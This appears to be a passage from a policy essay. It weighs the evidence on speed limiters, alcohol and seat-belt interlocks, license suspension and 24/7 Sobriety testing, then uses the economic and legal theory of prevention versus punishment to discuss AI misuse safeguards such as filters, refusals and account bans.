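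Other states have also passed or considered speed limiter laws. Maryland passed a law for drivers with a history of extreme or repeated speeding, and its pilot program is due to run from October 2026 through 2031. Washington State's law takes effect in 2029. Georgia's legislature voted to require limiters for convicted street racers, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Results from Virginia will take time. By July 16, Boleman had not been able to confirm that any judge there had ordered a driver into the program. The results may also be hard to interpret, because drivers can install a limiter before trial and the court can take this into account. A defense lawyer told Boleman that many clients would be advised to do this. People who volunteer early may be more careful than those who wait for an order, or may have better lawyers. To find out what the limiter itself does, Virginia would need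 to compare participants with similar drivers who got a suspension, and keep following both groups after the devices come out, since the UK drivers went back to their old speeds within a month.

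## Ignition interlocks and their alternatives, for drunk driving and seat belts

American courts ordered alcohol interlocks for drunk drivers long before any could order speed limiters, so researchers know much more about how offenders respond to interlocks. They have also followed similar offenders who lost their licenses or had to take frequent alcohol tests. For seat belts, the US government required interlocks for everyone, which kept 1974 cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Congress soon ended the requirement, and states later turned to laws and fines.

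### How an alcohol interlock works

Before starting the car, the driver blows into a breath sensor connected to the ignition. *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in the Blueprints registry of tested crime-prevention programs, says the engine usually won't start if the driver's blood alcohol concentration is above 0.02%. The usual legal limit in the US is 0.08%, so the device also stops people who have drunk only a little.

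A sober friend could pass this test for the driver, or the driver could start drinking after setting off. To prevent both, the device requires more samples during the trip, as Nieuwkamp, Martensen and Meesmann (2017) explain in *Alcohol interlock*. Depending on the program, a retest comes every 10 to 30 minutes, and the driver has a few minutes to pull over and take it.

Designers took about two decades to make ignition interlocks hard to fool. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes early prototypes that measured reaction time instead of breath. These often stopped sober drivers because people's reactions vary so much. The first breath-based model appeared in 1970 but had few defenses against cheating. In the 1990s, manufacturers added sensors that reject filtered air and samples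 that are too small. They also required drivers to hum while blowing, which takes practice, so an untrained helper is likely to fail.

The interlock also logs every breath test and engine start. If the engine started without a test, somebody has probably tampered with the device. Offenders typically have to bring the car in every 30 days so that staff can check the log, and some newer interlocks photograph the person blowing and report violations almost immediately. An alcohol interlock is therefore a monitor as well as a built-in limit. Elder and colleagues think this supervision may explain some of the drop in reoffending.

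The log can also identify drivers who need more help, because those who fail many tests are more likely to reoffend once the device is removed. Florida required treatment for drivers with three violations, each defined as two blocked starts within four hours. *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* (New Zealand Ministry of Justice, 2017) reports that the treated drivers reoffended 32% less than an untreated comparison group.

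### Reoffending with the device and after its removal

The best evidence comes from two randomized trials in Maryland. The participants had committed at least two alcohol-related traffic offenses, lost their licenses and won approval to get them back. Researchers assigned some to a program that required an interlock. The others could drive without one, but had to report to a probation monitor and were not supposed to drive after drinking. The trials thus compared a built-in limit with a form of monitoring, whereas most interlock studies compare interlock users with drivers whose licenses are suspended.

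| | First trial (1999) | Second trial (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,387 | 1,927 |
| Time with the interlock | 1 year | 2 years |
| Reduction in alcohol-related violations during that time | 64% | 36% |
| Reduction afterward | None in the next year | 26% over the next 2 years |
| Interlock group who neither installed one nor got a waiver | 14% | 22% |

In the first trial, 2.4% of the interlock group committed an alcohol-related violation during the first year, compared with 6.7% of the other group, a relative risk of 0.36. This is the only randomized trial in Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a review that found no lasting benefit after the device was removed. Over both years of the trial, 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the other group committed a violation, so the offenses the device prevented in the first year weren't just delayed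 until the second.

Only about 64% of the interlock group installed the device. The researchers counted everyone they had assigned to the program, so the results show the effect of requiring an interlock, which is what a court or licensing agency controls. The effect of actually having one could be larger. But the interlock group also had to take part in treatment and support programs, which may account for part of the effect.

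Reviews of less rigorous studies give similar results. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports a median 67% drop in re-arrests across 13 studies while drivers had interlocks. After the interlocks were removed, re-arrest rates returned to about the level of the comparison groups. In several studies, the offenders with interlocks differed from those with suspended licenses, for instance by being older or richer, which might explain part of the drop. Elder and colleagues think it explains little, because the first randomized trial found a similar effect and the same drivers reoffended much more once they no longer had the device.

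WSIPP's *Ignition interlock devices for alcohol-related offenses*, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, is more optimistic about what happens after removal. It estimates that the effect shrinks by 38%, which would leave more than half of it in place. WSIPP pooled only four studies, and one of them was the second Maryland trial, which came out after the other two reviews had finished collecting evidence. (Blueprints puts that trial's lasting effect at 32%, but this seems to be the figure for all four years.)

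Two years with an interlock may change habits in a way that one year doesn't. A program in Nova Scotia also had a lasting effect, possibly because it included mandatory counseling, though its comparison group was people who had turned down an interlock. It seems safest to count on the device only while it is in the car. Drivers in the UK speed limiter trials likewise returned to their old speeds when the limiter was turned off.

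Crash figures are less favorable to interlocks than arrest figures. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks crashed about 3.6 times as often as those with suspended licenses, and repeat offenders about twice as often. Both groups of first-time offenders had about the same rate of single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, so most of the extra crashes probably involved sober drivers. People with interlocks drive more because it is legal for them to drive. In California, they also crashed more than suspended drivers, but about as often as the general public. Interlocks therefore leave the ordinary risk of letting someone drive, which suspensions avoid to the extent that people obey them.

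### How offenders avoid the device

Most drunk drivers never get an interlock. US police make about 1.4 million drunk-driving arrests a year, but only about 200,000 interlocks were in use by 2009. In the programs that Elder and colleagues reviewed, participation ranged from less than 1% to 64%, with a median of 13%. Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, puts the US installation rate at about 20% in 2013.

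Many drunk-driving offenders would rather have a suspended license than an interlock. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that fewer than 10% of those offered the choice took the interlock. The device is expensive, embarrassing and hard to ignore, while a suspended driver can keep driving and probably won't be caught. In New Zealand, offenders typically paid at least NZ$150 for installation and another NZ$150 a month in rent. Only 228 of 11,692 eligible offenders there received an interlock sentence in one year, and about half of those 228 got the license they needed to drive with the device.

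Requiring interlocks helps only to a limited extent. New Mexico began extending its requirement in 2003 and applied it to every convicted drunk driver from 2006, but by that year only 25% of people arrested for drunk driving had an interlock. About a third of those arrested were never convicted. Others told the court they had no car or agreed not to drive, and could then use a car registered to somebody else. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice considers a fully mandatory program unenforceable, because the state would have to make each offender produce a car and then stop them from driving any other.

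Offenders are more willing to accept an interlock when the alternative is harsher. When one court offered a choice between an interlock and house arrest with electronic monitoring, about two-thirds of offenders chose the interlock. The threat of house arrest was useful here mainly because it got people to accept a built-in limit.

Low participation reduces the total benefit. If 20% of offenders install an interlock and it cuts their reoffending by 67%, reoffending among all offenders falls by only about 13%, assuming those who install one would otherwise reoffend at the same rate as the rest.

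*Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, cites a study that linked laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers to 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths. Another study found 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes in states with such laws than in states with no interlock law. These differences are surprisingly large, because only 35% to 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have a previous drunk-driving offense. Even if a fifth of those drivers had an interlock, a 67% reduction among them would prevent only about 5% of the deaths. The laws may also deter people who want to avoid getting an interlock, or states that pass them may be stricter about drunk driving in other ways.

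Offenders who do install the device can still drive another car. Voas describes a sample of interlock users in New Mexico, 1.9% of whom police rearrested for drunk driving in a car without an interlock. These drivers made up 76% of rearrests, so only about 0.6% of users were caught in a car that had the device. Some programs check the odometer for suspiciously low mileage, but it is unclear what they do when they find it.

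Attempts to fool the device itself are a smaller problem. Drivers have tampered with the power supply, had passengers blow for them and used air stored in balloons. Voas says the device detects or defeats most of these tricks, and regular inspections seem to discourage tampering. Nobody appears to have a reliable count of successful attempts, which leave little evidence.

In the first year of New Zealand's interlock program, the devices logged 989 blocked attempts to drive after drinking, almost nine for each of the roughly 114 licensed participants. The number of dangerous trips prevented may be far lower, because New Zealand sets the alcohol threshold at zero and a driver may have tried several times in one evening. Still, the program stopped many attempts by people who had already been convicted and knew the device was there.

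### License suspension

License suspension has the strongest record of the traditional penalties for drunk driving, ahead of fines and jail, according to Elder and colleagues. It also costs the state little. But a suspended driver usually still has a car, much as a user banned from one AI model can still open another.

Most people with a suspended license seem to keep driving. Voas puts the share at up to 80%, and Governing's *Vehicle Speed-Limiting Technology Gets a Foothold in State Law* mentions research that puts it at 75%. California DMV (2020) reports that people who drive on a suspended or revoked license are about three times as likely to crash. This doesn't mean suspension makes them worse drivers, since the state suspended their licenses because of how they drove.

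Most of these estimates depend on what drivers admit or on arrests. In *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (McCartt, Geary and Nissen, 2002), private investigators secretly watched 93 people who had lost their licenses after a first drunk-driving conviction. The investigators watched each person for four hours on a weekday morning and four hours on a Friday or Saturday evening. In Milwaukee, 30 of the 34 people they saw traveling (88%) drove at least once. In Bergen County, New Jersey, 8 of 22 (36%) did, and the others walked, got a ride or traveled some other way.

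New Jersey punished driving on such a suspension with 10 to 90 days in jail, a fine and at least another year without a license, while Wisconsin had no mandatory minimum penalty. In discussion groups, New Jersey offenders also thought they were much more likely to be caught. But the Milwaukee drivers had worse records to begin with. About two-thirds had received another suspension in the five years before their arrest, compared with 17% in Bergen County. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the law from that of the drivers' habits, or the effect of harsher penalties from that of a greater fear of being caught.

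Even so, suspension changed some people's behavior. Investigators watched 28 Bergen County drivers both during the suspension and after they got their licenses back. Seven drove during the suspension and 15 drove afterward. Eight hours of observation will miss many trips, so the number who drove while suspended was probably higher than observed in both places.

### Twice-daily testing in South Dakota

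South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program, which began in a few counties in 2005, controls drinking instead of driving. As a condition of release, people arrested for drunk driving had to stop drinking and take a breath test at a law enforcement office twice a day. RAND's *Frequent Alcohol Testing Lowers the Likelihood Offenders Will Be Rearrested* (2020) explains that anyone who tested positive or missed a test went to jail immediately, typically for a night or two. More than 30,000 people had taken part by early 2017.

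The program has no device to get around, and offenders can't avoid it by saying they don't own a car. An offender who borrows a friend's car still has to take a test the next morning. But the program is far more intrusive than an interlock. Participants can't have a beer at home, and they have to fit two visits a day around work and family. Some programs now use an ankle bracelet that detects alcohol through the skin, which eliminates the visits but takes about 90 minutes to two hours to register a drink.

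Kilmer and Midgette (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, studied 16,513 people arrested for a second or third drunk-driving offense. They compared offenders using differences in when counties adopted the program. Whether a county had the program affected an offender's chance of joining it, but presumably had little to do with that person's character. Simply comparing participants with other offenders could be misleading, because judges may choose people who are especially likely or unlikely to reoffend.

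They estimated that participation lowered the chance of a new arrest or the loss of probation by 13.7 percentage points, or 49%, in the first year, which implies a drop from about 28% to 14%. APPAM's *Criminal Deterrence*, a summary of the research, reports that for people on their third offense, the reduction was 52% after one year, 38% after two and 33% after three. The benefit seems to fade more slowly than that of most interlock programs, although these figures are cumulative from the first arrest, so part of the later reduction comes from the first year.

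The effects may extend beyond driving. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, reports that counties with the program had 12% fewer arrests for repeat drunk driving and 9% fewer for domestic violence. *Association of an Alcohol Abstinence Program With Mortality* (2023) links participation to about a 50% lower risk of death. An interlock is less likely to have such effects because it doesn't stop anyone from drinking at home. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice reports that people with interlocks still drink about as much and drive about as much as before, but do the two at different times.

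24/7 Sobriety may not work as well elsewhere. The grant summary describes plans to study a copy of the program in North Dakota, where early arrest and death figures had raised doubts. The 49% reduction isn't directly comparable to the 64% to 67% for interlocks, because it covers probation violations and arrests for any crime, while the interlock figures cover only drunk driving and related offenses.

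### Certainty and severity

Researchers often cite 24/7 Sobriety as evidence that a quick and nearly certain penalty deters people better than a harsh but unlikely one. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in an influential 2013 review of deterrence research that longer prison sentences seemed to add little deterrence, while a higher chance of being caught could add a great deal. He found weaker evidence that speed matters by itself.

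Outside 24/7 Sobriety, most drunk trips end without an arrest, and a court may take months to punish the few that don't. Longer sentences therefore do little to deter drivers who expect to get home safely. The program's breath test the next morning is a stronger deterrent, even if the penalty is only one night in jail.

Hawaii tried the same approach with drug users and other people on probation. Its HOPE program used frequent random drug tests and sent people to jail for a few days soon after each violation. In a randomized trial published in 2009, HOPE participants were less than half as likely as others on probation to be arrested for a new crime within a year. The US government then funded a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with more than 1,500 people. The results, published in 2016, showed no overall reduction in arrests compared with ordinary probation.

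Supporters of HOPE have argued that the four new sites lacked the leadership of the judge who created it. If so, the approach may be hard to spread, since most places won't have such a judge. Another possible explanation is that ordinary probation at those sites was better than Hawaii's, which left less room for improvement. This kind of program may also suit drinking better than crime in general. Two breath tests a day catch almost all heavy drinking, and the drinking is a direct cause of the offense, but a drug test is weak evidence of whether someone is committing burglaries.

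The failed replication is a good reason not to assume that "swift and certain" sanctions work everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people respond to a high chance of being caught, because a program can punish every violation it detects and still miss most of the crimes it is meant to prevent.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s, few Americans wore seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags, but this was taking longer than planned. As a stopgap, it required cars to have a warning light and buzzer in 1972. Drivers quickly learned to silence the buzzer by knotting the belt or fastening it permanently behind the seat.

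From August 15, 1973, new cars had to have a seat belt interlock. *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) explains that a sensor detected when someone sat down in front, and the engine would start only if that person then pulled out or buckled the belt. Because this order was required for every start, people could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt knotted or buckled.

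Westefeld and Phillips (1975) had observers record belt use in 19 US cities for *Safety Belt Interlock System*. The table shows their results for November and December 1974.

| Cars | Safeguard | Lap and shoulder belt | Lap belt only | No belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 models | Interlock | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| 1973 models | Light and buzzer | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| Before 1972 | Little or none | 5% | 11% | 84% |

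The interlock raised full belt use to about eight times its level in cars one year older. Some of the increase may have come from a new design that joined the lap and shoulder belts, so that people no longer had to fasten the shoulder belt separately. But the share of people in the front seats of the new cars who wore both belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in November.

The researchers also telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third said someone had disabled the interlock, most often by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13% left it connected but sometimes or usually got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or starting the engine before sitting down. So almost half of the drivers had gotten around the interlock when their cars were at most about a year and a half old.

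Their most common reasons were that the belt was uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable. About one driver in five reported an interlock malfunction, usually that the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened, and about half of these drivers still had the problem. 59% had an unfavorable view of the interlock and 36% a favorable one.

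NHTSA had some warning of this. Before requiring the interlock, it funded a study of rental cars in which drivers used belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and on 49% to 51% with only a buzzer and light, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own cars. People rarely bother to disable a safeguard in a car they have for a weekend, so the study was a poor guide to how long the effect would last in cars they owned.

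Owners complained to Congress in large numbers, and in late October 1974, about 14 months after the seat belt interlock requirement took effect, Congress ended it. The new law also prohibited NHTSA from requiring a continuous buzzer. The Transportation Research Board blames the rushed introduction and the lack of proper field trials. It also says that the interlock was intrusive, since a driver couldn't let the car idle without a belt on, and that many people weren't yet convinced belts made them safer. Owners of cars that already had the interlock could have it disconnected, and NHTSA said in a letter that it had no rules governing this.

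Alcohol interlocks have lasted much longer than the 1974 seat-belt interlock, though they are more intrusive. Unlike that device, they affect only a small group with little public sympathy, and they let people in this group drive when they otherwise couldn't. They are also inspected monthly, so a convicted drunk driver who unplugs one risks losing the right to drive, while a car owner who unplugged the seat-belt device in 1974 risked nothing. Refusal training in an open-weight AI model is like the 1974 interlock, since the user can remove it and nobody will check.

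### Belt laws and reminders

After the ban, NHTSA required only a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. This reminder had almost no effect in a test with rental cars in Phoenix, where 13.1% of drivers with it wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without any reminder. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, a government survey a few years after the interlock ended found that only about 20% of people wore belts, so the interlock evidently hadn't created a lasting habit.

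Belt use rose after the states began to require it. In 1984, the federal government ordered automakers to phase in automatic protection, but offered to drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Automakers lobbied hard for such laws. The states didn't meet the target, but by 1992 the laws covered 93% of the population. Police campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket", which started in North Carolina in 1993, made tickets more common and publicized them. By 2002, 75% of people wore belts, and the rate in federal surveys has been around 90% since the mid-2010s.

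Fines don't explain all of the rise in belt use, because belts became more comfortable and public opinion changed over the same decades. Comparisons between states better show how much enforcement matters. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. It was 69% in the other states, nearly all of which allowed a ticket only if police had stopped the driver for something else. Both groups of drivers could be fined, but the first group was more likely to be caught.

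The size of the fine also seemed to matter. In 1998 and 1999, states where a ticket cost at least $30, including court costs, had belt use about 6 percentage points higher than states where it cost less. These are simple comparisons, and states with tough laws may also have had more careful drivers. But they suggest limits to the idea that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, since a fine can be too small to notice.

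The public disliked fines too. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection in cars by about two to one over any policy that forced them to buckle up, whether by an interlock or a fine. Belt laws survived anyway. Drivers who objected could ignore the law on most days without being caught, whereas the interlock interfered with every trip. The laws were therefore less effective at first but easier to tolerate, which gave the police and the states decades to strengthen them.

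Researchers have since tested gentler interlocks. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. The institute recruited 32 people in Maryland who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt. After a week in a car with a strong reminder, half of them got a car that wouldn't shift into gear until they buckled up. Drivers were 21% more likely to wear a belt with this interlock. But they had the car for only a week and it wasn't their own, so this study has the same weakness as NHTSA's rental car test.

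### Drunk-driving technology in every new car

In 2021, Congress returned to the idea of putting a device in every new car. It ordered NHTSA to write a rule requiring technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Unlike a court-ordered interlock, the system must work passively, without making the driver blow into a tube. It could use, for instance, cameras that track the driver's eyes or sensors that measure alcohol in the air or through the skin.

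NHTSA was due to issue the rule in November 2024 but still hadn't in late October 2026, according to Fix (2026) in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a critical column in Blaze Media. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, reject social media claims that new cars would have a government "kill switch" from 2027. Automakers will need time to comply after NHTSA writes a rule, so the requirement is probably still years away.

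The main technical obstacle is false alarms. Fix reports NHTSA's warning that a system that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong millions of times a year. If a million cars each start four times a day, they start about 1.46 billion times a year, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce nearly 1.5 million mistakes. Americans buy about 15 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the number of mistakes would grow quickly.

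Drunk drivers, like people who misuse AI models, are rare enough that false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms. If one start in 1,000 involves a drunk driver, and a detection system judges both drunk and sober drivers correctly 99.9% of the time, half of the people it stops will be sober. A court-ordered interlock avoids much of this problem because it is installed only in the cars of people who have already driven drunk.

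A false alarm would also be more serious than a chatbot's refusal if it left someone stranded at night or unable to reach a hospital. NHTSA could allow an override for emergencies, but a drunk driver could use it too. The law also lets NHTSA choose a system that limits the car's speed instead, which would do less harm when the system is wrong. Whatever NHTSA chooses, a sober owner whose car would not start will have the same motive to disable the system as the owners of 1974 cars did, and there will be no monthly inspection to discourage tampering.

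## Prevention or punishment: the economic and legal arguments

Economists and legal scholars compared prevention with punishment long before AI developers had to choose between them. Economists mostly ask which leaves society better off after counting the cost of enforcement. Legal scholars also ask whether a government should make an offense impossible even if it can do so cheaply.

### When a penalty deters

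*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to do better that way than by spending the same time and money on something else. In the simplest version, someone offends when the gain is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose a theft brings $500 and one thief in ten receives a penalty worth $4,000. The expected penalty is $400, so the theft pays. It stops paying if the penalty rises above $5,000 or the chance of punishment rises above one in eight.

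In this version, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but Becker shows that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment, and people who dislike it respond more to a harsher penalty. Becker thought US crime data suggested that offenders on the whole like risk, which would fit the evidence from drivers that certainty matters more than severity.

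Catching more offenders requires more police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Governments can therefore be tempted to catch few people and punish them very harshly, as Becker says Britain, the US and similar countries tended to do in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An AI developer has the opposite problem, because its software can check every conversation cheaply but a ban is a mild penalty. If a new account costs a fraudster $50 and a fraud brings in $500, the fraud is profitable even if the developer always catches it.

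Catching people sooner can make up for some of this weakness. Suppose each fraud brings in $30. If the developer closes the account after the tenth fraud, the fraudster has made $300 from a $50 account. If the developer closes it after the first, the fraudster loses $20 and has no reason to try again. This only works when misuse pays off gradually, as spam and small frauds do, and not when one answer is worth more to the attacker than any number of accounts.

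Calling the police makes the possible penalty much larger but also less likely, since the police have to identify the person, find them and prove the case.

Becker aims to minimize the total loss from crime, which includes the harm and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. The best policy usually leaves some offenses unpunished because catching everyone would cost too much. Punishments differ in how much loss they cause society. A fine causes little overall loss because somebody else receives the money, while prison harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers money. Banning a user is closer to prison, since the user loses the service, the developer loses a customer and nobody receives anything.

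### When to prevent the act instead

According to the standard theory, a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of being caught. If an attack does $1 million of damage and the police catch one attacker in ten, the right fine is $10 million. Hardly anyone could pay that, which is one reason a government might try to prevent the attack instead.

Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation in 1984, and used similar reasoning in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) to classify methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when it applies and who enforces it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives a fuller version of the argument. The law can act before someone does something dangerous, after they do it, or only after it causes harm. For example, a town can fence off its reservoir to prevent pollution, fine a hotel for having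 no sprinklers even if there has never been a fire, or let the victims of a fire sue.

A blocking filter is like the fence, and an account ban is like the sprinkler fine because the developer can impose it before harm occurs. A penalty for the act can also be smaller than a penalty for the harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the person pays only when harm occurs, they must have at least 500 to lose for the penalty to deter them. If they pay every time they act, they need only 50. This is an argument for banning people who attempt misuse without waiting to see what they do with the answer.

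According to Shavell, the choice between prevention and sanctions depends on how much an offender can pay, how likely they are to be caught, who knows more about the act, and what enforcement costs. The size of the harm matters mainly in relation to what the offender has to lose. A spammer does a little harm with each message and may be deterred by the threat of losing an established account, but someone who wants to start an epidemic could never pay for the harm.

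Making the developer pay for misuse would partly solve this problem, since a large company has more to lose than most of its users. US law does something similar with credit cards by limiting customers' liability for unauthorized charges to $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. A developer that had to pay for misuse could choose the cheapest mix of limits and monitoring. But the worst disasters would bankrupt the developer too. Shavell gives this reason for regulating nuclear plants in advance instead of relying on lawsuits after an accident.

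An attacker who uses a stolen account from a country that won't cooperate with the police is unlikely to be caught, while an employee who misuses a company account is much more likely to be. A developer could therefore reasonably set stricter limits for anonymous customers than for a bank's staff.

Differences in knowledge often favor sanctions. In Shavell's example, a state that can't tell who will threaten someone with a gun may do better to punish threats than to stop everyone from carrying one. Similarly, a programmer knows whether they own the code they are testing, but the AI developer doesn't. The argument favors prevention when the authorities know more, as when a regulator knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't. An AI developer with expert advisers may likewise know that an experiment is dangerous when a student asking about it doesn't, though a warning might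 be enough in that case.

Shavell's example of absurdly expensive prevention is a police officer in every car. A speed limiter now does part of that officer's job, and a filter can check every request to a model for about 1% more computing. But prevention also stops useful acts, and software hasn't reduced that loss much. Shavell observes that regulators tend to write rules only where they can judge with some confidence. They require hotels to have sprinklers, but don't usually decide how much wood a hotel may keep in its basement. A developer can be similarly confident about blocking instructions for making a nerve agent, but not about deciding how much detail a programmer needs about a software flaw.

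These factors conflict for hacking. Attackers are hard to catch and can do more harm than they could pay for, which favors a limit. But the user knows far more than the developer about whether the work is legitimate, which favors sanctions. Verified access eases the conflict because the developer knows more about the user and the user has more to lose.

### When to restrict an AI model's abilities

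In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI. They describe a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the abilities they need, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and then society responds. Safeguards can act at any of these stages. For example, a model can refuse to write a fraudulent e-mail, an e-mail provider can filter it out, or a court can punish the sender.

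They generally prefer the later safeguards because more facts are available by then. A model asked to write a polite e-mail about an unpaid invoice has little evidence of whether the request is malicious, but the e-mail provider may know that the same message went to thousands of strangers. Later safeguards can also be very effective. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it.

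Anderljung and Hazell think restricting abilities is warranted when later safeguards aren't good enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be narrow. Their clearest example is a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules. In 2021, two researchers reversed this setting and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known nerve agents.

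Protecting people from an unknown poison is difficult, and punishing a poisoner doesn't save the victims. The developer of a program that can design poisons could instead keep it on its own servers, block results above a certain toxicity, and give approved researchers a way past the block. Others could still build their own version, since the program's creators used public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people who can design poisons this way. They suspect that controls on chemical ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order matter even more.

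They also propose a formula for weighing a restriction, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

- The value ratio is the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use.
- The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that the restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, multiplied by its average effect on the misuses divided by its average effect on the uses.

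A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it causes legitimate users. For a sense of scale, they mention an early OpenAI program for detecting AI-written text, which caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, a ratio of only about 3. The formula leaves out the cost of running the safeguard. It also compares a restriction with doing nothing, though the realistic alternative is often monitoring.

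Filters were crude when Anderljung and Hazell wrote. For example, OpenAI's image generator had refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Filters for narrow subjects have since become far more precise, which strengthens the case for them, but the spread of capable open-weight models weakens it.

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety isn't a property of a model, because the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. They concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model. Their argument is convincing for phishing, because e-mail filters work well. Anderljung and Hazell also have doubts about blocking phishing requests. The argument is less convincing for poisons and pathogens, where defenses outside the model may fail and one failure could kill many people.

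### The legal debate over making offenses impossible

Cheng illustrates the choice with mailboxes. If the post office collected letters in open baskets, nosy neighbors might read them. A legislature could raise penalties while police watched a few baskets, or it could require steel boxes, which stop nearly everyone without police. Steel boxes also make theft easier to detect, since a thief who cuts one open is likely to attract attention. An AI filter can likewise block misuse and help detect it by logging repeated attempts.

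Cheng mainly argues that penalties work badly against offenses that ordinary people commit often. The police can't catch most offenders, and harsh penalties for an unlucky few seem unfair. Officers also have to choose whom to stop, which leaves room for discrimination. A barrier affects everyone alike and stops people who would offend only if it were easy. The police can then concentrate on the determined few, so barriers make punishment work better too. This should partly apply to AI, since a refusal is enough to discourage many curious users. But a filter also keeps stopping some honest professionals, so reviewers aren't left with only the guilty.

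Legislatures often prefer penalties anyway because creating a new offense seems to cost nothing and shows that they disapprove of the conduct. Cheng suspects that rarely enforced speed limits also suit insurers, who get an official rule against speeding, and carmakers, who can keep selling fast cars. An AI company could similarly use a strict but weakly enforced usage policy to look responsible without losing customers.

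Rich counts something as an impossibility structure only if the government requires it, it makes an offense practically impossible rather than just unwise, and it applies to everyone, not only to people a court has found dangerous. An ignition interlock required in every car would qualify, but one that a judge orders for a drunk driver doesn't. A filter that an AI company chooses to install doesn't qualify, though a law requiring every developer to install one might. The difference matters because constitutional rights mainly restrict governments, and someone refused by one company can try another.

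Rich sees large benefits in preventing crimes completely, because there are no victims and nobody goes to prison or suffers a mistaken police search. But an impossibility structure replaces the "shouldn't" of traditional law with "can't". The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of control "technological management" and worries about its effect on communities that want their members to do the right thing for the right reasons.

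One objection to prevention is that breaking a rule is sometimes right. A driver may need to speed to get an injured person to a hospital, and a hospital's technicians may need to analyze malicious software during a cyberattack. Rich suggests exceptions for foreseeable emergencies but warns that people will abuse them. New York's speed limiters reduce the potential for abuse because pressing the override button lifts the limit for only 15 seconds. An AI developer could similarly check a user's identity, lift a block for an hour, and then review what the user did. This might work for malware analysis, but it would be reckless for weapons instructions because an attacker needs to get them only once.

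Another objection is that people sometimes get bad laws overturned by breaking them. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage and Texas's bans on flag burning and gay sex after the states had convicted people under those laws. If the states could have made these acts impossible, there would have been no convictions to appeal. People may also not realize that a barrier exists. Cheng answers that governments should be open about such measures and involve the public in designing them.

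This objection is fairly weak against one company's refusals, which users can see, criticize and avoid by switching models. It is stronger against data filtering, because someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the developer removed the knowledge or the model never learned it. It would be strongest against a law that made every developer block the same subject. Researchers might then struggle to show that the rule was too broad, because nobody could legally demonstrate how an unrestricted model would help them. The law could address this by letting independent researchers test unrestricted versions.

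The objection about moral choice is that people learn nothing from being unable to offend. Rich notes that a trial and punishment teach the offender and the public that an act is wrong, and that a very effective barrier leaves few occasions for this. Cheng replies that preventing harm and judging offenders are separate aims, and that courts can still punish anyone who gets past the barrier. This reply seems decisive for weapons, because the victims' lives matter more than giving someone the chance to decide against killing them. It is less persuasive for minor matters, such as whether a model should help write a cruel joke.

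Both Cheng and Rich think barriers might eventually create better habits, because people come to regard what nobody does as unacceptable. The UK speed limiter trials give this little support, since drivers sped up again when the limiter was off. But those drivers had limiters for four months, among other cars that had none, so the trials didn't test what would happen if everyone had one for years.

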